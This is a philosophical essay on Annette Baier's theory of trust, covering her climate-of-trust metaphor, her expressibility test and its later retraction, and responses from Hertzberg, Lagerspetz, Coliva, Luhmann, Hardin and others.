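Baier does not explain what she means by trust becoming "scarce or polluted". A natural interpretation is that trust is scarce when too few people give it or deserve it, and polluted when people go on trusting while others use their trust to deceive or exploit them. On this reading, trust is scarce among her customers after the poisoning. The workers she describes in 1991 have plenty of trust, but their firm uses it to exploit them behind a show of fatherly concern.

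The 1986 article can also be read more simply, with pollution meaning the "suspicion and anxiety" with which people now buy their food. On that reading, polluted trust is always noticeable because people feel suspicion. But this makes pollution hard to distinguish from scarcity, and it leaves no word for the cases that concern Baier in the lectures, where she says trust can be diseased while it looks healthy.

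People often notice when trust is scarce, because they have to check, lock up and ask for contracts where they didn't before. Baier remarks that in some cities one learns to look at the other passengers before sitting down on a bus. However, someone who has always lived in such a city may think this is simply how one takes a bus. The person in her other example, who leaves a friendly neighbourhood for a tense one, has something to compare it with.

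A gradual loss may be hard to notice for the same reason. Bok, in the passage reproduced in The Dish, says that damage to trust, like damage to the natural atmosphere, is cumulative and hard to reverse. The harm done by distrust can also be invisible. Baier says that people who suspect others of suspecting them lose opportunities, whereas the harms of unlucky trust are "more dramatic and less easily overlooked" (p. 124). For example, a person who never shares her plans with a colleague will not find out what they might have done together.

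Pollution is the greater difficulty for the comparison with air, because people may not notice when trust is polluted. In 1986 Baier treated disguised ill will as the special danger of trusting (p. 239), and in 1991 she warned of "bland and friendly" exploitation (p. 111). Her examples of such exploitation are the fatherly firm and the history of marriage, in which husbands and wives could trust each other in the good cause of raising children while the wives were worse off.

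Baier says trust is partly a pleasant feeling that other people are on our side, and this feeling is supposed to reflect their intentions. Workers in a friendly firm may have the same feeling whether or not the managers care about them. Baier thinks the feeling is good in itself so long as it is "not masking an evil", but the workers cannot tell from the feeling alone whether it is masking one.

Trust can even make people worse at noticing that it is misplaced. McLeod reports the view that trust gives us "blinkered vision", so that a woman who trusts her brother not to harm anyone will resist evidence that he has. Baier describes a wife who pretends to trust her husband, perhaps even to herself, and refuses to listen to anyone with unwelcome news. Baier calls such pretence a "low-grade infection" in an apparently healthy relationship (p. 112). Piper's list of the ways Baier thinks trust goes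 wrong also includes never checking on the people we trust for fear of insulting them.

In one of Baier's longer stories, a woman enters a bad climate of trust before she can know it is bad. She is a young academic, the first woman in her department. Two married colleagues pursue her, and their friend the chairman eventually tells her that he had always known it was a mistake to appoint a young, unmarried woman. Before she was hired, he says, "they" had passed her photograph around and discussed how likely she was to cause trouble. Later he shouts at her in a public hall to get married. She had distrusted him from their first meeting, so he did not betray her trust in him, and nobody had broken a contract or a promise. Baier concludes that the woman had trusted "her welcome into the university community" (p. 128), which had been doubtful since the photograph was passed around, though she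 learned about that only after she had taken the job.

Whether people notice an abuse of trust depends partly on where it takes place. Baier distinguishes letting people come close, which means lowering our guard, from letting them out of our sight, which means no longer knowing what they are doing. We typically know "exactly what is happening" when somebody attacks us at close quarters, though we cannot stop it (p. 145), but we may not know when somebody we trust at a distance is acting against us. Customers of a fraudulent savings bank, for example, may notice nothing wrong until the money runs out.

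None of this strictly contradicts the remark about air. Baier says we notice trust *only* when it becomes scarce or polluted, which means it can also become so without our noticing, just as carbon monoxide can pollute air without a smell. But the remark encourages the comforting assumption that we would notice if something were wrong, and much of Baier's writing on trust gives reasons to reject that assumption.

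The word "we" in the remark also needs care, because some people can safely pay less attention to trust than others. Baier argues that men could ignore the kinds of trust that do not fit the model of a contract, while women could not, because most of their daily dealings were with people who had more or less power than they did (p. 249). She adds that women, workers and former slaves "cannot ignore the virtues of watchful distrust" (p. 253). Philosophers disagree about whether everyone should start from the same default. McLeod contrasts Tony Coady, who thinks we should by default trust what others tell us, with Karen Jones, who thinks the right default depends on the climate and on the matter in question. Baier's examples support Jones's view. In the lectures Baier says that the long history of trust alongside inequality may partly justify the "decent vigilant people" who are suspicious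 of any attempt to restore a climate of trust (p. 111).

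## When trust should be inspected

People who wait for trust to fail before thinking about it may be exploited for years, so Baier also looked for a way to judge trust while it still works. She rejected the assumption, shared by the few moral philosophers she had found writing on the subject, that trust is good and that disappointing it is wrong unless there is a special excuse. Without justice, she says, people tied together by trust are only "a group of mutual blackmailers and exploiters" (p. 253). Breaking trust is in itself no more wrong than breaking silence, unless we have reason to think that most familiar kinds of trust are morally sound.

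### The husband and the wife

Baier applies her test to an old-fashioned marriage in which the father leaves the care of the children to the mother. Even if they disagree about details, he is sensible to leave those to her, as a householder leaves the drains to a plumber. But if he comes to suspect that she is raising their daughters to be "patriarch-toppling Amazons" and their sons to subvert his values, he will sensibly stop trusting her and send the children to boarding school or to female relatives of his choosing. It is enough that her wishes for the children conflict with his and that she is willing to sacrifice his concerns, even if he thinks she still cares about them.

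Baier then adds threats and concealment. If the wife would lose her children and her income once her husband caught her, she can reasonably go on doing as he wishes, and he can reasonably expect her to. If she is good at hiding things, she can reasonably count on that too. The arrangement may be stable even if each suspects the other of being willing to do harm. Trust can therefore be sensible on both sides even though "something is morally rotten in the trust relationship" (p. 255).

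Baier first proposes that decent trust does not depend on successfully threatening the trusted person, or on that person successfully covering up breaches. She then generalises this into what she calls an expressibility test, under which trust is morally decent if it would survive each party knowing what the other relies on. A relationship is bad to the extent that either party relies on something in the other that this knowledge would weaken.

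If the wife relies on her husband's blindness, or on her ability to charm him into forgiving her, he will look more closely once he knows this, and the charm will work less well. If he relies on her not realising that he exploits her, or on her "servile devotion" to him, Baier expects that finding this out will start to cure her of both the ignorance and the devotion, and give her a motive for being untrustworthy. But if each relies on the other's love for the children, they can say so without harm, and probably with some benefit.

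Fear is a harder case. A shopkeeper with a gun to his head knows that the robber is counting on his fear, and knowing it makes him no less afraid. Baier argues that a wife of normal pride who learns that her husband counts on her fear will use her discretionary power to make herself less vulnerable to him. But she needs some room to act, and a wife with no money and nowhere to go might know what her husband relies on and change nothing. It is then hard to see how the marriage fails the general test, though it still fails Baier's first version, which rules out dependence on threats.

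### What passes the test

Baier says that love, concern for a common good and professional pride normally survive exposure, while stupidity, ignorance and gullibility normally do not. Generosity, good nature and a forgiving temper may or may not survive it. Equally forgiving friends can know that they count on each other's forgiveness, but someone who discovers that others have been counting on her generosity and giving nothing back may well stop trusting them.

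Baier also accepts some reliance on fear and ignorance. People trust one another not to commit open crimes partly because criminals have reason to fear the police, and it would be unsettling to learn that nobody feared the police. Citizens can trust intelligence officers with national security while knowing that the officers rely on the public's ignorance of certain things. Baier says that what people find offensive depends on the goods at stake and on how else the parties are related.

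The test works only if people resent being used. Baier calls this *thumos*, Plato's word for the spirited part of the soul, and assumes that a normal person has enough of it. If not, she admits, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass my test" (p. 257). This is a large admission, given her example. A wife brought up to believe that devotion to her husband is her purpose in life might be pleased to hear that he counts on it. The more completely she has accepted her position, the better her marriage would do on the test. Baier never claimed that this was the only test of trust, so she could still condemn such a marriage, but only on other grounds.

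Baier would also need them for the death squad in her 1991 lectures. Its members may rely on one another's courage and loyalty and be happy to say so, but the test leaves out their victims. In the lectures, she says that when people become conscious of their trust, they should first check "the nature of the enterprise" it serves (p. 110).

In 1986 Baier herself worried that the test neglects networks of trust, and that it hardly applies to brief encounters, such as those between readers in the library stacks, or to trust between generations that never meet. She suspected that these two faults were connected. They are awkward for her remark about air, because much of the trust it describes is brief and impersonal. The test works best for relationships like marriage, where two people have time to find out about each other.

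### Why it is not a contract

Baier answered the reader who accused her of returning to contracts that contract theorists are not the only ones who make things explicit, and that she makes different things explicit. A contract theorist might ask what division of money and childcare the couple would have agreed to as free equals. Baier asks whether the husband could tell his wife why he is so confident that she will do as he wishes. The couple can leave the services each performs as vague as they usually are in a marriage, but they must make explicit each person's reliance on the other's state of mind, which contracts do not normally mention.

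She also does not assume that the two are self-interested, that they chose the relationship, or that they have equal power. She does acknowledge one debt to contract theory. A contract is invalid if one side obtained it through fraud, which works on the other side's ignorance, or duress, which works on their fear. Baier describes her test as a generalisation of the assumptions behind that rule.

### Inspecting the roots

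On the last page of the article, Baier separates whether trust could pass the test from whether anyone should apply it. An infant's trust in its parents might pass in principle, though the infant cannot take part in such an inquiry. This worries her less than the case of adults whose trust is sound, but for whom "the attempt to apply it will ensure its failing the test" (p. 260). Her remark about the fragile plant expresses this second worry.

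She explains that some trust would survive if both parties suddenly became aware of what each relies on, but not if they had to find out through a slow and possibly painful process. Suppose the husband and wife do rely on each other's love for the children. If they both simply knew this, their trust would survive. But the husband may have to find out by questioning his wife, watching her, and asking what she would do if he lost his money. By the time he has his answer, she has good reason to think he does not trust her, and she may no longer trust him.

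Baier therefore suggests that it may be wiser to use the test only "where some distrust already exists". But she warns that waiting for distrust is "a very risky bet on the justice" of the system of trust one lives in. Waiting does little harm where people usually become suspicious when something is wrong. But where exploitation is friendly, the people with most reason to inspect their trust may feel no suspicion. The bet is also riskier for some people than for others. If the marriage is unfair and neither spouse looks into it, the wife bears most of the loss.

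Luhmann wrote that civilizing trust includes an element of reflexivity. Baier takes this to involve trusting one's own trust, and she replies that we may have to give up some civilization for the sake of justice. We could avoid that sacrifice only if we could also trust our distrust. Frequent suspicion isn't enough for this, since a jealous husband who suspects everything would ruin a sound marriage by inspecting it.

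### Giving up the test

By 1991 Baier no longer believed in the test. In a footnote on page 154 of the lectures, she calls it unusable, "as recognized then", and says it assumed that people understand human motives better than they do. The footnote slightly overstates her earlier doubts. In 1986 she had said the test would "at least be usable" to justify people in breaking out of corrupt relationships (p. 259), and had doubted only whether to apply it to trust that nobody suspects. The point about motives is new. A husband who doesn't know why he is confident in his wife cannot tell her why, even if both are willing to talk.

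Baier reached this view while arguing with the philosopher Bernard Williams, who had asked which motives, egoistic or altruistic, could lead rational people to depend on one another. She thought many motives don't fit clearly into either category. One writer treats a parent's concern for a child as a rare case of unselfishness, and another as concern for the survival of the parent's own genes. She preferred the approach of Patrick Bateson, who had described how lichens, sticklebacks and small birds called dunnocks cooperate. We can find out in what conditions dunnock parents succeed in raising their young without settling what their motives are, and Baier thought we could study the conditions of human cooperation in the same way.

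Baier uses the handshake as an example of how people build trust without knowing each other's motives. She had heard that the Romans grasped each other by the elbow, which put both strong right arms out of action. In a modern handshake, the gripping hands are also briefly useless. Both greetings make each person a little more vulnerable and a little less dangerous.

The retraction is only partial. In the first of the two lectures, Baier still says that if someone does what others trust her to do only because she fears the consequences, that attitude, "if known", would give them good reason to stop trusting her (p. 112). This applies the old test to one side of the relationship. Baier also still says that trust involves a belief in the other person's good will, so motives still matter. She seems to have kept the test as a description of sound trust but given up hope that people could use it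 to find out whether their own trust is sound.

### What to check, and when

Baier relies on people's judgement, rather than the test, to decide which matters to check and which to leave alone. Most dealings involve some of each. A client who stands over his builder and queries every move may find that she refuses to finish the job. If he knows so much more than she does, Baier asks, why didn't he hire unskilled workers and give them orders? Other people may be so afraid of giving offence that they don't check even for miscounts that would be easy to make and easy to point out politely. Baier says some business dealings go wrong simply because the two sides are unclear about which matters are open to checking.

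The timing of an inspection also matters. Baier would phone a new babysitter by arrangement, but she thinks a surprise visit would be offensive. She does not say why, though a likely reason is that the babysitter has agreed to the call, whereas a surprise visit is meant to catch her out. Timing is harder to settle when the stakes are higher. A country that trusts an ally to defend it from missiles may want evidence that the ally is doing so now, but Baier asks whether "now" means today or this minute. She counts such questions about "the timing of the audits" among the really hard ones (p. 123).

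She did not believe rules could answer them. In one of her stories, a student rents a cottage in the west of Ireland. Every evening the farmer who owns it walks over with milk and often stays for tea, bringing one or two of his children. On the last evening he comes alone and stays unusually late. He says he can't let the neighbours see him on the road at that hour, and that with his stiff leg he needs help up the hill to another path. On the hillside he trips her and tries to rape her, and she fights him off.

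A month of such evenings had given the student good evidence about her landlord. Only distrusting him throughout would have been sure to protect her, and Baier thinks living that way usually means giving up too much. The student felt "slightly alarmed" by his conversation that night, but she went with him because she pictured him lying injured on the hill. A rule to act on her suspicions would not have settled whether slight alarm was reason enough to let a lame man climb alone in the dark.

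Baier also doubts the usefulness of traditional maxims. "Never trust rashly" doesn't help anyone who cannot already tell which trust is rash. Someone who forgives an offender seventy times seven leaves other people exposed to him, and someone who looks too hard before leaping may end in "lonely paralysis" (p. 135). She says we seem to have no choice but to check when we are suspicious and trust when we are not (p. 121). This is close to her 1986 advice and carries the same risk. By the end of the lecture, she concedes that our spontaneous mistrust can be "fairly unreliable" too.

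### Designing positions of trust

In the second lecture, Baier recommends also applying judgement to the design of institutions. If a position puts the right pressures on whoever holds it, the people who depend on that person have less need to know his motives. Her main example is the United States Constitution, which she considers a fairly successful mixture of trust and vigilance. A president may serve only two terms, and Congress and the press watch what he does. But Supreme Court judges serve for life during "good behaviour", and no special court decides whether they have met the high standards people expect of them. The public largely trusts them to monitor their own trustworthiness.

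Adding a check isn't always enough, as bribery in Congress shows. Voters can throw out a legislator who takes bribes, but the interest group that bribed him can bribe his successor. New inspectors might help, but someone would then have to inspect them. Baier suggests that adjusting the network of trust may be more efficient, as well as "nicer", than replacing trust with closer inspection and threats (p. 152). She does not say what adjustment would stop the bribery. Her general suggestions are to give vulnerable people more power, to balance power among those who have it, and to provide ways to make amendments and hear grievances.

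Some of these arrangements reduce the risk that worried Baier in 1986. A two-term limit takes effect whether or not anyone suspects the president, and it need not insult him, because it applies to every president. Children can't examine their parents' motives, but Baier describes a similar arrangement in godparenting, a device by which parents accept supervision from someone outside the immediate family (p. 171).

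But people often design institutions only after something has gone wrong. Baier says it takes very little acumen to see that a savings-bank system has failed when elderly clients turn to suicide after losing their money, and that the real test of judgement is redesigning it. By her own account, the American system also needed a civil war and later civil disorder to extend the vote and make the extension effective.

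### When checking does the damage

Institutions that check people can also do harm, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She asked whether complex systems of accountability and control "themselves damage trust", according to the publisher's note reproduced in Diversity Reading List's *A Question of Trust*. She complained that public-sector workers had to account "in excessive and sometimes irrelevant detail to regulators and inspectors", as quoted in BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002).

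Baier's account suggests how demands for irrelevant detail might do damage. An official who must justify every detail has less room to use discretion and more reason to do whatever is easiest to defend, and may end up like the administrators who cut every department equally. The inspector gives up some of the benefit of trust without becoming much better at detecting ill will.

The presenter of the BBC programme, a former inspector, disagreed with O'Neill and defended the culture of accountability. Someone who objects to excessive and irrelevant checks can still welcome relevant ones, so the two positions are closer than they sound. It also matters who is objecting, because people who find audits burdensome often hold power over somebody else's money or welfare. Times Higher Education's *In the news* (2002) reported a joke among Cambridge dons that O'Neill was well qualified to lecture on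 accountability. She had sat on the university's governing council, which took the blame when Cambridge wasted millions on a new accounting system.

Baier would press this point harder than O'Neill does. Because she defends the distrust that less powerful people feel, she would ask whether an inspection protects them or merely gives another powerful body a hold over the people who serve them. She would also resist the ranking that opens O'Neill's (2002) *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. Confucius told a disciple that government needs weapons, food and trust, and that a ruler who cannot keep all three should give up trust last. O'Neill finds this convincing and observes that weapons did not help the Taliban once their foot soldiers had lost trust and deserted. The example shows how much a regime depends on trust, but Baier would also take it as a reminder that some trust deserves to collapse.

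### Whether judgement needs rules

Piper complains in *Baier's Hume* that Baier offers too few principles. The chapter belongs to Piper's *Rationality and the structure of the self* (2013), a Kantian critique of the Humean view of the self. Piper agrees with Baier that trust deserves a central place in ethics, but not that our judgement goes beyond our rules. Piper replies that "judgment just is the application of general rules and principles to particular cases" (p. 556). On this view, a parent who decides when to phone the babysitter is applying some rule, whether or not she could state it. Piper also finds a categorical imperative implicit in Baier's work, "trust in sustained trust and trustworthiness to sustain it", while noting that Baier declined to make any one virtue supreme.

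Such an imperative would have helped the student in Ireland no more than "never trust rashly" would. Anyone who applies a rule must recognise that it covers the case in front of her. If she needed a second rule for that, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on. Piper could answer that rules guide judgement even where they do not settle every case. Baier accepts this for institutions, where she allows rules of thumb drawn from experience. They disagree most about individual decisions to trust, and there Baier's examples make her position the stronger one.

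Piper's other, stronger objection is that Baier answers only the tactical question of how to protect ourselves in surroundings that may be corrupt. Improving those surroundings would require knowing what people owe one another, which Piper says includes tolerance, compassion, respect and dependability. "Tactical" is unfair to the lecture on institutions, which is largely about improving the conditions for trust. But Piper also argues, as the lecture does not, that we become more able to trust as it becomes less shaming to admit our moral weaknesses. If so, how fragile trust is under inspection depends partly on how people respond to what they find. For example, a wife can let her husband ask about her doubts if she expects him to be kind about them.

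Baier replies to Kantians that agreeing on obligations already requires trust. She argues this against T. M. Scanlon's principle that people must do what they have assured others they will do, which he would justify by showing that nobody could reasonably reject it. Baier imagines people called Friends who reject it. They refuse to give specific assurances because they want to remain free to do whatever seems best when the time comes. To learn whether their objection is reasonable, Scanlon has to believe that they mean what they say and are not, for example, secretly trying to undermine capitalism by weakening people's faith in assurances. If he trusts them that far, he and they already recognise a more basic kind of fidelity than the one they are discussing (p. 163).

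The argument shows that people cannot establish trust from nothing by agreeing on principles. It does not show that the principles are false or unnecessary, and Piper is right that Baier's objections do not remove the obligations. Even if two people have to trust each other before they can discuss their obligations to each other, they still have those obligations.

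## Whether unnoticed dependence is trust at all

In her reply to Scanlon, Baier assumes that people can trust each other before they have thought about trust. She assumes the same in her remark about air, since people can only fail to notice something that is already there. Some philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein agree that most trust is unthinking, but object that Baier still treats it too much like a judgement about risk. Some social scientists, by contrast, hold that a person who has never considered the alternative is not yet trusting anybody.

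The main question is whether a person can trust without ever having thought that things might go otherwise. Baier's sleeping train passenger is a good test case because she may not think about the man beside her at all until she wakes up and finds her bag gone.

### Trust from the side of the person trusted

The Finnish philosopher Lars Hertzberg thinks philosophers have missed part of what trust is by asking only when it is wise to trust someone. In *On Being Trusted*, he asks what it is like to be trusted, using a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* (1950). A boy named Pedro leaves a street gang in Mexico City for a reform school. The principal sends him on an errand with a 50-peso note and tells him how important it is not to lose it. A member of his old gang attacks him outside the gates and takes the money, and Pedro is too ashamed to go back.

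If the principal had dropped the note by accident, Pedro might well have pocketed it. He felt bound to look after it because the principal had trusted him with it despite having every reason not to. Hertzberg concludes that the weaker a truster's outside reasons for trusting are, the more strongly the trusted person is obliged. If Pedro had thought that the principal was merely calculating the odds, he might have tried to outsmart him. Hertzberg quotes Lawrence Becker's remark that accounts of trust as an estimate of trustworthiness "appear to eliminate what they say they describe".

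The principal knew what he was doing and hoped to give Pedro some self-respect, so this is not a case of unnoticed trust. Hertzberg concedes that the principal may not truly have trusted him. But it is useful to look at the train example from the side of the person trusted. The man in the next seat can see that the passenger is asleep and her bag is within his reach. He may feel that this places a demand on him even though she has never thought about him, in which case she is the only one who doesn't notice her trust.

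Hertzberg also argues that good and bad motives play different roles in how people make sense of one another. When a stranger gives correct directions, nobody asks why. If he lies, people look for an explanation, such as that he hates tourists or is ashamed to admit he doesn't know the way. Hertzberg is not making a claim about how often strangers lie. If he is right, ordinary trust does not need a reason, although suspicion does.

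Baier wrote that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in someone's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will. Hertzberg points out that these are different requirements. The first makes trust a conclusion from evidence, and the second makes it the default. He accuses Baier of treating them as much the same and then insisting on the first.

Hertzberg's best example is Baier's discussion of children. Baier asks why a child who has become aware of trusting her parents should be confident in them, and answers that the parents share many of the child's concerns. Hertzberg thinks the natural answer is that they are her parents. He imagines a child with Baier's reasons musing, "My parents probably won't burn down the house, since they live here too." She sounds to him like a child who has already lost her trust and is working out whether her parents may still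 be useful.

The parody is a little unfair. Baier was asking about a child old enough to wonder, and she says that infant trust is simply there until something destroys it. Hertzberg also quotes her statement that "intentional trusting" requires awareness of one's confidence as though it applied to all trust, but Baier allows for unconscious trust on the same page. Piper, in *Baier's Hume*, reads her the opposite way, as ruling out any attempt to reconstruct trust from "consciously acknowledged risks".

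Hertzberg's stronger point is that a child cannot assess the good will of the adults around her before deciding to learn from them. She learns from those adults what it is to have a reason for doing or believing anything, and so she also learns from them how to assess.

### Trust that people do not mention

Olli Lagerspetz, the philosopher Baier answered in 1997, has done most to explain why trust is usually tacit. In *Trust in Wittgenstein*, Lagerspetz and Hertzberg describe a shopper who gets too little change and notices only afterwards. It is correct to say that she had trusted the assistant, although she may never have thought about it or had any feelings about him.

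Lagerspetz and Hertzberg conclude that trust doesn't have to be something going on in a person's mind. We can ask a patient whether he is still in pain, and ask again five minutes later, but asking someone in the same way whether he is still a Republican would be a joke. They think trust resembles being a Republican in this respect. It shows in how a person behaves over time, including the precautions she doesn't take. They object to Baier's claim that trust has a special "feel", because her example of moving to a tense neighbourhood describes what distrust feels like.

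They also think that Baier's definition of trust as accepted vulnerability leaves it unclear whose point of view she is taking. Suppose a host invites a good friend to dinner. If someone asked the host whether she trusted him not to pocket the family silver, she would ask what the questioner meant rather than say "Of course!", since the question implies that he might. From her point of view, she has not made herself vulnerable at all. But if he does steal the silver, a police officer will note that she turned her back and gave him the chance.

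Baier later explained that to accept vulnerability is just to be at ease with it, which partly deals with this, since the host is certainly at ease. But "vulnerability" still describes the dinner as the police officer sees it, and a definition that combines his view with the host's can make her sound more calculating than she was.

*Trust, Ethics and Human Reason* (Faulkner 2016) reviews a 2015 book in which Lagerspetz went further. According to Lagerspetz, trust is "dys-appearing", which means that it enters people's thinking only when dysfunction becomes a real possibility. This is close to Baier's remark about air, but Lagerspetz concludes, as she does not, that there is no attitude of trust to define. He thinks this because talk of trust describes a relationship from a particular standpoint, and its meaning changes with the speaker and the occasion.

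Faulkner objects with his own example. He would not tell his partner "I trust you not to read my diary," because saying it would suggest that he didn't. But if a third person said it about him, it would be true, presumably because of something in his attitude. This seems right. The oddity of mentioning trust explains why people rarely mention it, but doesn't settle whether their unspoken attitude is trust.

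Lagerspetz does not defend everything Baier calls trust, and he and Hertzberg criticise the climate remark itself. Suppose a reader goes to a safe library, never thinks about the other readers, and nothing unusual happens. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg ask what we add by saying that she trusted them, when we could say that she was hardly aware of them. If trust is only the absence of distrust, each of us trusts most of humanity. They also cite Baier's example of a wife who goes to bed trusting that a brain disease will not turn her husband into a violent madman. If it did, she probably wouldn't think he had betrayed her.

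Their own view is that speaking of trust implies that some conduct would count as betrayal. Saying that people in one town trust each other can be informative if the speaker is comparing it with another town where everyone locks the front door. So on their view trust can go unnoticed, but much unnoticed dependence is not trust.

Karen Jones's *Trust and Terror* (2004) offers another way to describe the library. It uses the term "basal security" for a person's background sense of how safe she is among others. This sense need not be directed at anyone in particular, and people seldom put it into words, but it affects which dangers occur to them. Two passengers may know the same facts about theft on trains, yet one falls asleep while the other holds on to her bag all night. Terror can destroy this sense of safety without changing what a person believes about how likely harm is.

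Baier's shoppers may have lost this basal security, which people have in very different amounts. Mackenzie (2020), in *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust*, argues that abuse and injustice can produce self-reinforcing patterns of distrust. One of her examples of vulnerability is a teenager who escapes sexual abuse at home, becomes homeless and may meet further violence in a shelter. A girl with that history is unlikely to take the stranger beside her for granted. But basal security may be a condition that makes trust easy rather than trust in anyone.

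### Hinge trust

Annalisa Coliva, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, makes the boldest case for unthinking trust. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, starts from *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein's notes from 1949 to 1951. Wittgenstein compared statements that nobody seriously doubts, such as that the earth has existed for a very long time, to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn. Coliva's argument has six steps.

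1. Nobody can question everything at once. A historian who wants to know whether a letter by Napoleon is authentic, to use an example from Lagerspetz and Hertzberg, already accepts that the world existed in Napoleon's day.
2. People acquire their hinges, along with their language and their methods of checking, by relying on parents, teachers, textbooks and their own senses.
3. A child cannot first verify that these sources are reliable, because she does not yet have any way of verifying things.
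4. Her reliance therefore comes before any belief for which she could give reasons. Coliva calls it a stance, by which she means an openness to people and things that does not question them.
5. Adults take the same stance towards experts, strangers and the floor under their feet. It is trust in the full sense, and "hinge trust" is only a name for trust where it shows most clearly.
6. Good will, commitment and readiness to feel betrayed belong to richer relationships that include trust, such as marriage or loyal friendship. They are not part of what trust is.

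The first four steps are hard to reject. They also improve on Baier's argument from newborns, because a sucking reflex would not explain how a child comes to believe an adult who says that this colour is blue.

The fifth step needs more support. People must leave some things unquestioned, but it does not follow that the man in the next seat has to be one of them. A child who never doubts the adults around her might learn from them to keep hold of her bag on trains. Coliva replies that trust is our default with strangers too. We expect that people in the street won't turn into killers, and that a taxi driver in a new country will take us where we ask. She thinks waiting for strong evidence in such cases would be a symptom of psychosis.

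She also allows exceptions. Parents hiring a babysitter for a one-year-old may sensibly begin by neither trusting nor distrusting the applicant and check her references first, because so much is at stake. People can give up even a hinge, as they did with Wittgenstein's example that nobody had ever been on the Moon, which they abandoned about two decades later without any harm to their ability to reason. The claim that trust is the default with strangers therefore looks like a plausible generalisation about social life, but the argument about how children learn does not establish it.

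Coliva supports the sixth step by imagining that she trusts her daughter to boil some water before guests arrive for dinner. If the daughter forgets, dinner is ten minutes late, and it would be weird to feel betrayed or even resentful. Conversely, a demanding parent may feel betrayed by a child's poor marks without ever having trusted the child to get good ones. The dinner example is less of a problem for Baier than for people who tie trust strictly to betrayal, since she said that trusters can also be merely "let down".

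To take this step, Coliva gives up the distinction between trust and reliance. She thinks that ordinary speakers use the two words interchangeably, and like C. Thi Nguyen, who describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, she allows that people can trust ropes and search engines. On her account, Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, trusted him. She does distinguish trusting a car to start from using a faulty one because there is no other, but this contrast does not separate all the cases that Baier's distinction did. Suppose the customer in Baier's shop stops worrying about poison because she is sure that everyone is too frightened of the guards to use it. Coliva would have to say that the customer trusts her fellow shoppers again, even though she thinks only fear restrains them.

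### Confidence, and trust as a choice

Niklas Luhmann thought people used the word "trust" for several different things. *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann 2000), first published in 1988, begins with familiarity, the unavoidable fact of living in a world one knows one's way around. Within that world, people have confidence when they expect things to go on as usual and do not consider alternatives. They are confident that politicians will try to avoid war, and that a car won't leave the road and hit them on a Sunday walk. They ignore such possibilities because these are rare and because they would not know what else to do.

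Luhmann holds that trust requires a choice. Someone who buys a used car could have chosen not to, and parents who leave a babysitter alone in their flat could have stayed at home. They see that they may be disappointed and go ahead. People who leave the house each morning without a weapon, and do not think of carrying one, have only confidence in his view. He seems to have changed his mind about this case, since Lagerspetz and Hertzberg quote an earlier statement of his that whoever goes unarmed among others "puts trust in them".

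Luhmann distinguishes confidence from trust by how people react when it fails. When confidence fails, they blame something outside themselves, but when trust fails, they have to consider their own part in it and may regret their choice. He therefore calls a possible harm a danger if it would come whatever one decided, and a risk if it would result from one's own decision. A war is a danger to most citizens however likely it is, while buying a car is a risk even if the make is reliable.

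Coliva says that hinge trust involves dependence but no risk. By Luhmann's definitions, that is a good reason not to call it trust. Coliva and Luhmann could agree about everything the sleeping passenger does and feels and still disagree about whether the word "trust" applies.

The choice of word matters to Luhmann's sociology. He expects people who lose confidence to feel alienated and perhaps withdraw into small local worlds, whereas people who lack trust stop doing particular things, such as investing their money or seeing a doctor early. Calling both "trust" would make it harder to see why many people in one society are unhappy but carry on as before, while people in another have stopped investing in industry.

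But Luhmann admits that his distinction between trust and confidence depends on how people see their situation. A patient can regard a visit to the doctor as a risky choice or as part of an unavoidable confidence in medicine. Elections can turn confidence in politicians into trust, which may become confidence again if voters decide that voting changes nothing. Luhmann also says that trust can be routine. A commuter might have decided years ago that sleeping on trains was worth the risk, and now fall asleep without thinking about it. Luhmann would presumably say that she trusts, yet she may be giving her neighbour no more thought than a passenger who never made such a decision.

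An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) uses a similar distinction against Baier's example of the plumber. It argues that she does not really trust him to do an honest job, because she knows that if he doesn't, she can complain, refuse to hire him again and warn the neighbours. Instead, she has confidence in an arrangement that gives him reasons to behave. This explains why she doesn't worry about sloppy work she would notice. It is less convincing about the danger that most concerned Baier, harm the plumber could hide or pass off as an honest mistake, because a customer cannot complain about something she never discovers.

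Russell Hardin, an American political scientist, required the truster to have a definite expectation, though not to make a choice. In McLeod's summary of his "encapsulated interest" account, trustworthy people want their relationship with the truster to continue, so they include the truster's interests among their own. To trust people is to expect this of them. A regular customer, for example, may expect it of a shopkeeper who wants her to come back. She has a reason for her expectation, and she or anyone else can ask whether it is a good one.

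The sleeping passenger has formed no view of her neighbour's interests. Even if she had, she would have little reason to trust him under Hardin's account, because they will probably never meet again. Diego Gambetta's definition, which Lagerspetz and Hertzberg criticise, excludes her even more clearly. He counts a favourable expectation as trust if the perceived probability of cooperation is above one half, and she has not perceived any probability.

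These accounts make trust easy to assess, but they count some relationships as trust that few people would. McLeod describes a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He would be trustworthy by Hardin's standard, since he serves many of the women's interests in order to keep the relationships going. The women would not consider him trustworthy if they knew why they had their jobs. Gambetta even allows that a slave-owner trusts his slaves if he is sure they will not deprive him of their labour by mass suicide. Lagerspetz and Hertzberg think this example refutes the whole approach. The example at least shows that a well-founded expectation about someone's behaviour is not enough for trust.

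### Baier between the two positions

Baier discovered Luhmann's earlier book, *Trust and Power*, while revising her 1986 article. In note 5 she admitted that she had "blurred these distinctions", meaning the distinction between trust and familiarity and the one between distrust and the mere absence of trust. She was not referring to confidence, since Luhmann's essay on it came out two years later. Baier cites that essay in a footnote to her 1991 lectures, for the view that trust always involves an assessment of risk, which would make it redundant to call trust risky. The footnote is attached to the sentence where she calls a climate of trust a "risky thing to set one's sights on".

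Baier agrees with Hertzberg and Coliva that trust can exist before anyone thinks about it. She is closer to Hardin in holding that trust includes a belief about the other person, but she says this belief is "usually implicit" (1991, p. 112) and concerns his good will, not his interests. She can combine these views because she treats the truster's exposure to harm as a fact about the truster's position. A passenger's neighbour can take her bag whether or not the passenger has thought about it. Luhmann, by contrast, thinks risk exists only where someone makes a decision.

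A remark in brackets on page 235 of the 1986 article suggests that Baier would count unconsidered trust as trust. She says it is a plausible condition for "proper trust" that it survives both parties becoming conscious of it. This implies that it was already trust before anyone was conscious of it, and that their awareness shows only whether it was sound.

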